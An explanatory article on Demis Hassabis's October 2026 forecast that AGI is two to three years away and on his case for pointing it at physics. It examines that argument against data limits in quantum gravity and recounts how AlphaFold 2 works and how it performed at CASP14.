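# Demis Hassabis's October 2026 prediction that AGI will transform science first, especially physics

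## What Hassabis said about AGI, science and physics

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, in 2010. He was previously a chess prodigy, video game designer and neuroscientist. Two of DeepMind's systems made him famous: AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a Wall Street Journal profile published in October 2026, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, was two to three years away and that he hoped to use it to work on physics. Press summaries combined these remarks into a prediction that AGI will transform scientific research first, and physics above all.

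Hassabis had given up the daily running of DeepMind by then. In August 2026, he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He would also continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to design drugs. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and reports to Pichai. The restructuring followed model delays and a string of high-profile exits, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. The Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) still called him chief executive in October, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). His posts matter a little for weighing his words, because he now advises on Gemini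 instead of managing it, and the one company he still runs depends on AI succeeding in medicine.

### What he means by AGI

Hassabis gave his fullest definition of AGI in January 2026 at Davos, the meeting of business and political leaders. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said an AGI must have every mental ability that people have, "and I mean all". Proving somebody else's conjecture is not enough, because people can also come up with conjectures. Neither is predicting protein structures, as his own AlphaFold does. He wants a system that could produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, or a new genre of art, as Picasso did, and he adds the physical skill of a top athlete. He reserves the word "superintelligence" for things no human can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions, so none of these abilities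 would count.

Others use the term AGI more loosely. Benjamin Larsen, who leads AI safety work at the World Economic Forum, described a working definition that requires only human-like cognitive performance across a range of digital settings, and acknowledged that some systems already meet it to some extent. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, written for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 程 (2026) joked that the AGI next door had arrived a month earlier.

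The strict definition has an odd effect on the claim about physics. A system that cannot invent a physical theory is not AGI as Hassabis uses the word, so "AGI will be able to do original physics" is true by definition and carries no news about the world. The date can still turn out wrong. It could also happen that a system with the ability exists and physics barely moves for years, because nobody can yet run the experiments that would tell a good new theory from a bad one. (For the ability itself he has proposed an Einstein test, in which a system that has learned only what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries must make the discovery on its own.)

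Hassabis brings up two kinds of existing AI whenever he discusses the road to AGI. One is the language model, a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its makers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude are all built on such models. In a conversation at Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis said that probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years had been how well transformers, the network design behind these models, worked for language. It turned out that a system could learn language from the internet without ever acting in the world. He told Kantrowitz that large general models of this kind will certainly be a key component of AGI. He left open whether they will be the only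 component, but leaned towards thinking that AGI will need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as memory, long-term planning and learning that continues after training ends.

A specialised system, by contrast, handles one kind of problem. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks, but it cannot summarise an email or suggest which protein is worth studying. Hassabis said at Stanford that, ideally, researchers would have built AGI slowly in a shared facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, perhaps ten years later than now looks likely, while specialised systems delivered cures in the meantime. By his account, then, science can advance without AGI, so a success by a system like AlphaFold is weak evidence about what AGI would change first.

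### How his dates moved

"It's soon," Hassabis told the Journal. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala reported both remarks in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, published in India's Free Press Journal, and calculated that two to three years from October 2026 means roughly 2028 or 2029. The other reports agree on the new window but disagree about the earlier ones. Kanchwala gave Hassabis's estimate from earlier in 2026 as three to five years, noted that other outlets had longer figures, and called the trajectory disputed.

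Interviews and transcripts from earlier in the year clear up most of the dispute. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) is based on a conversation in May, after Google's developer conference. The Stanford conversation also took place in May, and the university published it on 18 June.

| When he spoke | What he said about AGI | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, to Kantrowitz | Five to ten years away | 2031 to 2036 |
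| January 2026, on a World Economic Forum panel | Still on about the same timeline as a year before, when he gave a 50% chance by the end of the decade | An even chance by about 2030 |
| April 2026, as 澎湃新闻 reported | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026, to Axios | Around 2030, with 2029 now possible | 2029 or 2030 |
| May 2026, at Stanford, in the transcript from McDowell | About 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
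| October 2026, to the Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

"Three to five years" therefore fairly represents what Hassabis was saying in May, but not what he told Kantrowitz in January. 澎湃新闻 misreported the Stanford figure as three to five years with a further margin of a year, which counts the margin twice. The automatic transcript is also unclear, because it prints the year as "20, 30". His two answers at Davos in January differ slightly too, since an even chance by 2030 is more optimistic than a range that starts in 2031. He was probably speaking loosely both times.

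The October revision is drastic compared with Hassabis's January estimate of five to ten years, but much smaller compared with his May estimate. Between May and October, the middle of his range moved about a year earlier, and both ranges include most of 2029.

It is unclear why Hassabis shortened his timeline. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, called the technical progress behind the change an open question. 澎湃新闻 credited developments at Isomorphic Labs but did not quote him saying so. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) pointed to agents, AI systems that carry out a chain of actions with little supervision, but relied on what he had told Axios in May. In that interview, he admitted to choosing some terms that were "a little bit provocative" so that governments and economists would start preparing. He was talking about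 phrases such as "foothills of the singularity", so this is not good evidence that he adjusts his dates for effect, though he does want his forecasts to make people act.

### The remarks on science, physics and health

Kanchwala and Hunt both quote Hassabis as saying in the profile, "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." He told the Stanford audience that this was the business plan he took to British investors in 2010, when DeepMind was founded, and that it confused them. He explained there that solving intelligence meant building AGI, and that "everything else" meant science and medicine, particularly big scientific questions such as the nature of time and the nature of reality. He added that the second step had since become much broader than science and medicine. The slogan puts intelligence before its uses but doesn't specify the order of those uses.

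Three reports include the remark about physics, and they agree in substance. Kanchwala wrote that Hassabis wants to apply AGI first to physics and to work alongside human scientists on the next level of the field. 澎湃新闻 reported that he hopes to work out that next level with his AGI system and some great human scientists, and that this is one of the things he would most like to do first. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), which also mentions human scientists, gives the fullest account of his motive. It reported that he wants to use AGI to understand the nature of reality, and that physics is probably one of the first things to do with it. Only Kanchwala wrote that physics comes first, rather than among the first things. Hunt and 24matins did not mention physics.

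On health, he said that people might begin to feel the benefits of AI directly in their lives, according to 澎湃新闻. He saw no insurmountable obstacles, only "hard things, but not impossible things", a phrase that Kanchwala linked specifically to curing cancer. But he accepts that testing AI-designed drugs and turning them into finished medicines takes time, InternetUA reported.

### Three claims under one headline

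Reports of the profile mixed together a forecast of which field AGI will change first, a statement of what Hassabis would do with AGI, and a forecast of where the public will first notice AI. The evidence that he made these claims is much stronger for some than for others.

There is hardly any evidence that Hassabis predicted science would change before everything else. The summary under Kanchwala's headline has him saying that AGI "could first transform scientific research, particularly physics", but the article itself reports only that he wants to point AGI at physics. The closest statement elsewhere is in 澎湃新闻, which reported that Hassabis sees the first value of AGI in speeding up discovery, not in automating routine tasks. The Chinese word for "first" there, 首要, means first in importance, and a person can think science is the most important use of AGI and still expect offices to change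 sooner.

His remarks from earlier in the year suggest that he may expect something like that. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of the Davos panel, he said it was easier to see how coding and mathematics would be automated, partly because the output can be checked. He thought parts of natural science were much harder, and one of his examples was a prediction about physics, which may need an experiment to confirm it. In May he told Axios that coding agents were already making engineers much more productive, so software work was changing while AGI was, by his reckoning, still years off. These statements count against reading "science first" as a forecast about the order of events, and the October reports include no quotation that counters them.

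The claim about the public and health is better supported, with one reservation. Hassabis did say, in the context of medicine, that people may start to feel the benefits in their lives. The statement that they will feel them there *first* is the 澎湃新闻 reporter's wording, though it fits what Hassabis has written. In the August note to staff that Pichai and Hassabis made public, he said he had always believed "the No.1 application of AI should be to improve human health". He was setting a priority, and in the same passage he called on AI to prove its value to the world by helping to cure diseases like cancer. At Stanford he said more bluntly that the industry had to stop talking about curing cancer in the hypothetical and actually do it.

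Hassabis's remarks about physics and health, made in the same interview, are compatible as he seems to have meant them, though they would contradict each other if both were forecasts about what AGI will transform first. A deeper theory of space and time might be the greatest result an AGI could produce and still not affect daily life for decades, while a new cancer drug would reach patients without answering any question about the nature of reality.

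The remaining statement, about what he would do first, is well supported. It appears in three independently written accounts in three languages, though all draw on the same profile, and Hassabis has a long record of similar remarks. He said at Stanford that physics was his favourite subject at school and that he turned to AI because there were too many big questions to tackle in one lifetime without a better tool. The University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* quotes him calling AGI potentially "the ultimate general purpose tool to understand the universe around us". A wish cannot be false in the way a forecast can, but for Hassabis to sit down with an AGI and a group of physicists by the end of 2029, somebody must first build a system able to contribute an original theory. In January he had told Kantrowitz that the systems of the day were "nowhere near that".

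## Hassabis's argument for starting with science

Hassabis has often explained why he wants to use AI on science, but only in interviews and lectures, never as a formal argument. The fullest version comes from Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation with a senior Google executive in the journal Dædalus. With his remarks at Stanford and elsewhere added, it comes to roughly this:

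1. The deepest questions in science, such as what time is and how gravity fits with quantum theory, have seen little progress in more than 50 years, and there are too many of them for one lifetime. It makes sense to build a better tool first.
2. AI can already find good answers among more possibilities than any computer could check one by one, provided the problem meets three conditions.
3. Most natural systems have a structure that an ordinary computer can learn, so AI should work on a large share of scientific problems.
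4. Some solutions open whole new branches of research, and those problems deserve the most effort.
5. The deepest questions in physics do not meet the three conditions. They need a system that can ask the right question and form a good hypothesis, which today's AI cannot do and AGI could.

Conclusion: science is the most valuable use of AGI, and fundamental physics is one of the first things to try it on.

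AlphaGo and AlphaFold are good evidence for the claim about search. The claim about nature is a conjecture, as Hassabis himself says. The claim about AGI is partly true by definition. His argument therefore depends heavily on the conjecture, and on whether physics is short of ideas or short of evidence.

### What a problem needs before present AI can tackle it

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) listed the three conditions. The problem must have a huge space of possible answers. There must be plenty of data about that space, or a fast, accurate simulator that can produce some. The problem must also have a clear objective function, a number that the system tries to maximize or minimize.

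His standard examples are Go and protein folding. Go has about 10^170 possible positions. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^35, a negligible fraction. A typical protein is a chain of amino acids that could in principle fold into about 10^300 shapes, yet real proteins fold into the right one within milliseconds. Biologists call this Levinthal's paradox.

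By Hassabis's account, AlphaGo and AlphaFold get around the numbers in the same way. Each learned a model of which options are plausible, so that it had to consider only a tiny fraction of the whole space. (The description fits AlphaGo better, because AlphaFold goes from the sequence to a predicted shape and then refines it.)

The rules of Go are a perfect simulator, so AlphaGo could produce as many games as it needed by playing against itself. Nobody had anything comparable for proteins. Biologists had measured roughly 150,000 structures over several decades, which Hassabis said at Stanford was very little data for machine learning. In the transcript from McDowell, he recalls that most people thought the field was 10 or 20 years away from having enough data and the right algorithms.

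The objective in Go is to win, and for proteins it is to minimise free energy, because the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in his 1972 Nobel lecture that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. Predictions could also be checked directly against measured structures. Experimenters needed an average error below one ångström, about the width of an atom.

Brute force fails in a space this large, which is a reason to want AI. The expectation that AI will succeed is based on the data and the objective function rather than the size of the space.

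### Root node problems

Many problems that meet all three conditions aren't worth much, so Hassabis also looks for what he calls root node problems. He pictures all knowledge as a tree, in which solving a problem near the root unlocks entire branches of research. Protein structure was a root node problem because solving it opened new routes into drug discovery and the study of disease. In the Dædalus conversation he also named fusion energy, weather, materials design and fundamental mathematics.

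Quantum gravity is not on that list, though he seems to place it even closer to the root. In a July 2025 interview, which Fridman published in full as *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he called the nature of reality the ultimate question, whose answer would also settle what life, time and consciousness are.

However, a theory of quantum gravity could logically underlie everything else and still lead to few discoveries outside physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) discusses the separation of scales, meaning that many natural phenomena have a compact description at one scale of size or energy that leaves out the details of the others. Physicists could therefore discover laws one scale at a time, but a new law at the smallest scale may also change very little at larger ones. Chemists, for example, need quantum mechanics but have managed without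 a theory of quantum gravity. To show that such a theory would open up other fields, somebody would have to name a stuck problem in one of them that it would help to solve.

### Can an ordinary computer learn nature?

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis conjectured that any pattern found or generated in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm". A classical algorithm runs on an ordinary computer, as neural networks do, rather than a quantum computer.

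He calls his reason "survival of the stablest". Evolution shaped cells, weathering shaped mountains, and planets in unstable orbits are gone. What remains has survived a long process of selection, so its form has regularities that a neural network may be able to learn. Proteins are a good example. A chain that could not fold quickly into a useful shape would not have helped an organism, so AlphaFold only has to deal with the kinds of chain that survived selection.

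He told Fridman that factoring large numbers may be an exception, because if the numbers contain no pattern there is nothing to learn, and a quantum computer may be necessary. He was also unsure about chaotic systems. At Stanford he made a weaker claim, that most non-quantum things in the universe are computable. This is weaker because it omits the word "efficiently", and even brute-force Go is computable given unlimited time.

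The conjecture would be false if some natural system existed whose behaviour no ordinary computer could predict in a reasonable time, however much data it learned from. Large quantum systems are the obvious candidates. A full description of 300 quantum bits, the basic units of a quantum computer, takes 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That count alone doesn't refute the conjecture, because the same kind of count once made protein structures look impossible to predict. A proof that no shortcut exists would refute it. A large quantum computer that kept outperforming every ordinary one would also count against it, though less conclusively, unless Hassabis excluded the machine because it is man-made.

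Chaotic systems pose a different difficulty, because a small error δ in the starting measurement grows roughly as δ × e^(λt), where t is time and λ measures how fast errors multiply. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately therefore extends the forecast by only ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI lab Anthropic, concluded in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that even incredibly powerful AI could predict such systems only marginally further ahead. Hassabis could correctly reply that much about the weather is still learnable. But if "pattern" means whatever a learning algorithm can pick up, his conjecture becomes true by definition.

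He also appeals to P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. He suspects that the answer is no, but he thinks that training a network with a huge amount of computation lets it answer some very hard questions almost optimally in a practical amount of time. That's a fair description of AlphaGo, but it has little bearing on P versus NP, which concerns exact answers to the hardest cases. Good approximate answers to typical cases are compatible with either outcome.

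Even if the conjecture is right, it may not help much with fundamental physics. "Survival of the stablest" explains why things inside the universe have structure. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics did not outlast less stable rival laws, so the argument gives no reason to think that a network could learn them too.

Learning a pattern also differs from finding an explanation, a distinction the computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The standard mathematical theory of learning assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Aaronson compares this to a student cramming for an exam with last year's problems. The theory does not describe an Einstein, who makes predictions about things unlike anything yet observed, such as what would happen if the Sun suddenly disappeared. A system could satisfy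 Hassabis's conjecture by predicting every natural pattern without ever producing a theory.

### Information before matter and energy

Hassabis said in the Dædalus conversation that if the conjecture is right and ordinary computers can model most natural systems, that would support his idea that information is more basic to physics than matter and energy. He thinks the order of discovery may have misled people, and that perhaps physics should have started from information. Physicists had already built their framework around matter and energy when Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and John von Neumann worked out the theory of information and computation, which then had to fit into that framework. Hassabis also suspects that quantum theory is incomplete, and that a simpler description underlies it, one that an ordinary computer could handle.

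It's hard to say what would count against the general view, because no known measurement distinguishes a world made of information from a world made of matter that carries information. Somebody could probably also restate in terms of information any successful theory that took fields or particles as basic. The suspicion about quantum theory is easier to test. It would look less plausible if quantum computers keep pulling ahead of the best ordinary algorithms as they grow, and more plausible if ordinary computers turn out to simulate large quantum systems efficiently. AlphaFold is weak evidence for it, because AlphaFold learned from the measured shapes of proteins and never had to simulate the quantum behaviour of their electrons. Veo, Google's video model, is also weak evidence. Hassabis often praises how well it renders liquids, but he told Fridman that its clips are hard to fault by eye,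 "at least at a glance", which is a much lower standard than accurate calculation.

Hassabis's case for using AGI on physics doesn't depend on the information view. A physicist who thinks that fields are fundamental could want the same tool for the same reasons.

### Why quantum gravity needs more than another AlphaFold

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, and quantum theory describes matter and the other forces. Each works extremely well in its own domain, but they conflict where gravity is very strong and distances are tiny, such as near the centre of a black hole. A theory of quantum gravity would have to describe what happens there.

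The space of possible theories is enormous, but it is also badly defined. Nobody knows what mathematics the right theory of gravity uses, so there are no rules for generating every candidate theory as there are for generating every legal position in Go. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks or principles, and they place general relativity in the third group. In July 2026, they found AI discoveries in the first two groups but none in the third.

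There is little data that could decide between theories. Physicists expect the quantum effects of gravity to become strong at energies of around 10^19 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), while the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main particle accelerator, reaches about 10^4. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) notes that theorists can generate synthetic data, improve it systematically and regenerate it under different assumptions. Such simulated data is useful for training, but it can only show what a theory implies, not whether the theory is correct.

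Theoretical physics also has no agreed objective function. Theorists have long relied on guides such as symmetry and mathematical elegance, which Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data*, call "inherently subjective". A system that maximised elegance would find the theory that best fit one definition of elegance, which would be no reason to think the theory true.

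So Hassabis cannot simply build an AlphaFold for quantum gravity. Someone or something has to decide what to look for, and he thinks that is the hardest part of science. He told Fridman in a 2025 interview that taste, the ability to sense which question or experiment is right, separates great scientists from good ones, and that "naive search on top of a model" will not be enough to produce taste. He expected AI to become good at solving hard problems well before it could pose them. He thought it might eventually solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward, and OpenAI's agents have since solved one about fluid flow.

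Shalyt and colleagues describe the gap a little differently. They think new ideas are easy to come up with, and the hard part is estimating which are worth pursuing. They don't think AI lacks creativity, and they cite an OpenAI model's disproof of a famous conjecture in geometry as evidence. Top physicists judge ideas by a gut feeling that they rarely write down, so AI systems have little to learn it from. This is close to what Hassabis means by taste, and if Shalyt and colleagues are right, training on more text from the internet won't supply it.

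Hassabis also requires a good hypothesis to be testable with current technology. Many proposals about quantum gravity would not meet this requirement, so an AGI that satisfied his standard would have to come up with a feasible experiment as well as a theory.

### What if physics is short of data, not ideas?

Amodei used particle physics as his example of a field where more intelligence might add little. He wrote that today's particle physicists are very ingenious and have many theories, but lack the data to choose between them. He found it "not clear that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent", except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. He thinks the returns to intelligence differ from field to field, and he expects AI to speed up biology enormously.

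A standard rule of probability shows why the objection is strong. Suppose that two theories, A and B, compete to explain the same data:

odds of A over B after the data = odds before the data × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

Here P(data | A) is the probability of seeing the data if A is true. If both theories predict the data equally well, the fraction equals one and the odds don't change. A cleverer physicist cannot change them by thinking harder about the same measurements. Physicists can still decide between the theories by finding other existing data that the theories predict differently, showing that one theory contradicts itself, or getting new data.

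Physicists already have observations that their theories don't account for. Alexander and colleagues list dark matter, dark energy and the imbalance between matter and antimatter as evidence for something beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and the forces other than gravity. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* proposes training models on large experimental datasets, then searching the models for features that any good theory must reproduce. This is a decent answer for particle physics and cosmology, where an AGI might notice a connection that people have missed. It is less convincing for quantum gravity. None of the three puzzles clearly requires a quantum theory of gravity, and dark matter alone has many more candidate explanations than measurements to rule them out.

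Checks for mathematical consistency can eliminate theories without any new experiment. Alexander and colleagues tested this with Albert, a small specialised system that writes candidate theories in a formal language based on the rules of particle physics. More than 10^50 theories were possible, even with tight limits on what they could contain. The researchers gave Albert the Standard Model's basic symmetries and the particles that experimenters had confirmed before 1990, which left out the top quark, the tau neutrino and the Higgs boson. Albert then learned by trial and reward to write theories that passed three checks and agreed with one measurement, the mass of the W boson, which carries the weak nuclear force.

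One of the checks is easy to follow by hand. Each particle has a number called hypercharge, Y, and the theory breaks down unless the sum of Y³ over all left-handed particles equals the sum over all right-handed ones. (Handedness describes how a particle's spin relates to its motion.) For the heaviest family of particles in the Standard Model, which includes the top quark, the sums are:

- left-handed: 6 × (1/6)³ + 2 × (−1/2)³ = −2/9
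- right-handed: 3 × (2/3)³ + 3 × (−1/3)³ + (−1)³ = −2/9

The term 3 × (2/3)³ comes from the right-handed top quark. Without it, the two sides differ by 8/9, so a physicist can tell that something is missing without measuring anything.

After trying 320 theories, Albert had found six distinct ones that passed, and all six contained a particle with the top quark's properties. It estimated the top quark's mass at 178.9 ± 5 GeV (the measured value is 172.5 GeV) and the Higgs boson's at 146.9 ± 17.4 GeV (the measured value is 125.2 GeV). The consistency rules had already determined what kind of particle was missing, and the single measurement could only set the scale of the masses.

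That shows a theorist can get a long way with very little data. But people had supplied the symmetries and the rules of the formal language, and they already knew the answer. They had in effect turned one part of particle theory into a problem that meets Hassabis's three conditions: a space to search, a scoring rule and just enough data. That problem did not include gravity. Physicists still dispute the rules of quantum gravity, and after decades of work several approaches remain in contention.

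AI can also help work out what the candidate theories imply. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a method from string theory, one of the main approaches to quantum gravity. A neural network trained on mathematical examples picks up a pattern, which a scientist then states precisely and tries to prove. The computer can produce the examples, so there is no shortage of data. This method could reveal hidden contradictions sooner, or show that a theory makes a testable prediction after all.

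An AGI could also design the experiments that physicists lack. Hassabis told Fridman that a good experiment splits the remaining hypotheses into two groups, so that physicists learn something from either result. If every experiment ruled out half of the remaining candidates, narrowing 10^50 theories to one would take about 167 yes-or-no results. Real experiments don't divide theories so evenly, and in particle physics a single experiment can take decades to build.

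Amodei accepts this reply in part. He wrote that intelligence can help build the tools that collect new data, and that over time it gets around many of the obstacles that limit it at first. But this takes time. Alexander and colleagues hope to get new data from an upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider and from a proposed successor that would measure around 100 relevant quantities precisely. If AGI did arrive in 2028 or 2029, it could have a theory ready long before the successor was. A cheaper experiment that nobody has thought of could test the theory sooner, and finding one may be the most useful thing an AGI could do for physics in its first few years.

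The objection is much stronger against confirming a new theory than against inventing one. To find the bottleneck, Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing whether AI systems can work out the hidden laws of artificial worlds, or a known theory that has been withheld from them, as in the Einstein test. If the systems succeed but still make no progress on the open questions of real physics, the cause may be the complexity of the remaining theories or the lack of feasible tests.

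### Health first, and hypotheses from people

Two of Hassabis's own statements are in tension with the argument. When Manyika asked which benefits to humanity he would most like to see from his work, he put improving health and curing disease first. Energy, climate and the environment came next, with help from new materials. He called these the most important near-term uses of AI and did not mention fundamental physics. In February 2026 he predicted a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, reports that he again talked about medicine, materials and energy.

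Parts of drug design and materials science already meet the three conditions, so specialised systems can make progress there before anyone builds AGI. Fundamental physics doesn't meet them, so it has to wait for AGI. By Hassabis's own reasoning, then, AI in general should change medicine and materials before fundamental physics, even if he would use an AGI on physics first.

Hassabis also said, in the Dædalus conversation, that scientists should treat AI as a tool for "the next decade or so." Human experts would come up with the conjectures and hypotheses, and AI might make those experts 10 or 100 times more efficient. The systems might become more like collaborators only after that. A decade from early 2026 ends in 2036, but in October he expected AGI by about 2029, and by his definition an AGI can form its own hypotheses.

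Hassabis may have changed his mind. When the conversation came out, he was telling interviewers that AGI was five to ten years away, which roughly fits with AI remaining a tool for a decade. He may also want people to stay in charge for longer than they have to, since he said at Stanford that the first AGI systems should be "intelligent tools". But if human experts do have to supply the hypotheses until 2036, either AGI will arrive later than he now says, or the system that arrives in 2029 will lack the ability his plan for physics depends on.

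## AlphaFold: from protein structures to drug trials

AlphaFold is Hassabis's best evidence that AI can change a science. Its history since 2020 also gives some idea of how long an AI breakthrough takes to reach people outside the laboratory.

### The protein structure problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does in the body and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can easily work out the order of the amino acids from a gene, but measuring the shape of a single protein takes months to years, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. By then, experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

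*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) separates several questions covered by the phrase "protein folding problem". Physicists want to know which forces fold the protein chain and how it finds its shape so fast, a puzzle called Levinthal's paradox. A biologist studying a disease often just wants to know the final shape, and AlphaFold answers only that question.

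A computer could in principle find the shape by calculating the forces on every atom and moving the atoms step by step, but by 2021 this worked only for small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. Most progress came from studying evolution. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If the amino acids at positions 12 and 85 touch in the folded protein, a mutation at position 12 may spoil the fit unless position 85 changes too. Positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

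Biologists needed decades to make this idea work. Early methods could not distinguish pairs that touch from pairs that change together for other reasons, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). Better statistical methods helped a great deal from about 2010. In 2017, researchers showed that neural networks could extract good contact maps even from few related sequences.

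### How AlphaFold 2 works

The user gives AlphaFold 2 an amino acid sequence. The system searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table with one row per sequence and one column per position in the protein. One database covers about 2.2 billion sequences. If experimenters have measured the structures of similar proteins, the system can use a few of those too, but it often does well without them.

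The main part of the network, called the Evoformer, works on two large arrays of numbers. One represents the table of sequences, and the other represents how each pair of positions in the protein lie relative to each other. Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks uses each array to revise the other. For example, evidence that positions 12 and 85 change together alters the entry for that pair, and the pair entries then influence which parts of the table the network combines next. Much of this happens through attention, a mechanism that language models also use, in which a network learns which parts of its input should affect which others.

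The Evoformer also compares pairs in triangles. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 ångströms from C, then A can be at most 11 ångströms from C. The network therefore uses the entries for A–B and B–C to revise the entry for A–C, which steers it towards sets of distances that a real object could have.

Next, the structure module turns the arrays into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and starts with all the pieces at the same point. It then moves and rotates them in several rounds. Neighbouring pieces can separate, so the module can correct one region without moving the rest of the chain. A conventional physics program repairs any impossible bonds at the end, though this doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

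AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back into the network and repeats the process. Jumper and colleagues followed the predicted shape through four passes, or 192 blocks. For one fairly easy protein, the right structure appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the structure until almost the end.

Finally, the system gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well its surroundings will match a measured structure. The researchers compared these scores with the real accuracy of 10,795 protein chains and fitted a line:

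accuracy ≈ 0.997 × confidence − 1.17

A chain with a confidence of 90 would therefore have an expected accuracy of about 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, so the score is informative, but some chains are much more or less accurate than it suggests. David, Islam and colleagues warn in *The AlphaFold Database of Protein Structures* (2022) that a single model can contain both accurate and poor regions, so biologists have to check the part they need for their work.

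#### What the network learned from

DeepMind's researchers trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released by the end of April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured protein structures. They then used it to predict the shapes of about 356,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of measured and predicted structures. The new network was noticeably more accurate.

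The researchers trained AlphaFold 2 with a score that mainly measured how far its predicted atoms lay from their measured positions. The score did not include free energy, although Hassabis describes the objective as finding the shape with the lowest free energy. Most of the measured structures came from crystals, so Bouatta and colleagues think AlphaFold 2 is best understood as predicting the shape a protein takes under conditions where it is likely to crystallise. That shape often, but not always, matches the protein's shape in the body.

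The system also depends on having enough related sequences. Its accuracy falls substantially when the table contains fewer than about 30, and going beyond about 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs these sequences to find roughly the right shape, but can then refine it without relying on them much.

### The blind test of 2020

In the early 1990s, several groups reported great progress in predicting protein structures, but some of them had probably "predicted" structures they already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists therefore set up the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994. Every two years, the organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures are still unpublished. Teams submit predictions, usually within three weeks, and assessors compare them with the measured structures without knowing which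 team made each prediction.

The main score runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and compare the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. They calculate the percentage of these atoms that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, then average the four percentages. If the percentages were 70, 85, 95 and 100, for example, the score would be 87.5. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors in 2020, suggest as a rough guide that a score of about 20 is close to random, about 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as an experiment.

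Progress was slow for a long time. The New York Times headlined its report on the second round "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Scores changed little from the early 2000s until 2016, when the best median score for proteins with no detectable relative of known structure was about 40. DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold in 2018 and scored 58.9 on these difficult proteins. In CASP14, the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on them and 92.4 across all the test proteins.

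AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than the other 145 entries. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold 2's typical error was less than the width of one atom, while the next best method's was about the width of two. For every team, these figures leave out the worst-placed 5% of each protein.

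The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the unidentified group had either nearly solved the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory could check with a protein in a microbe's cell membrane, because nobody knew its structure and so nobody could have cheated. The laboratory had X-ray data from the protein but had failed to work out the structure for almost a decade. X-ray measurements of a crystal lose part of the information needed to reconstruct the shape, but researchers can often recover it if they start from a good enough guess. AlphaFold 2's prediction was good enough, and the laboratory solved the structure easily.

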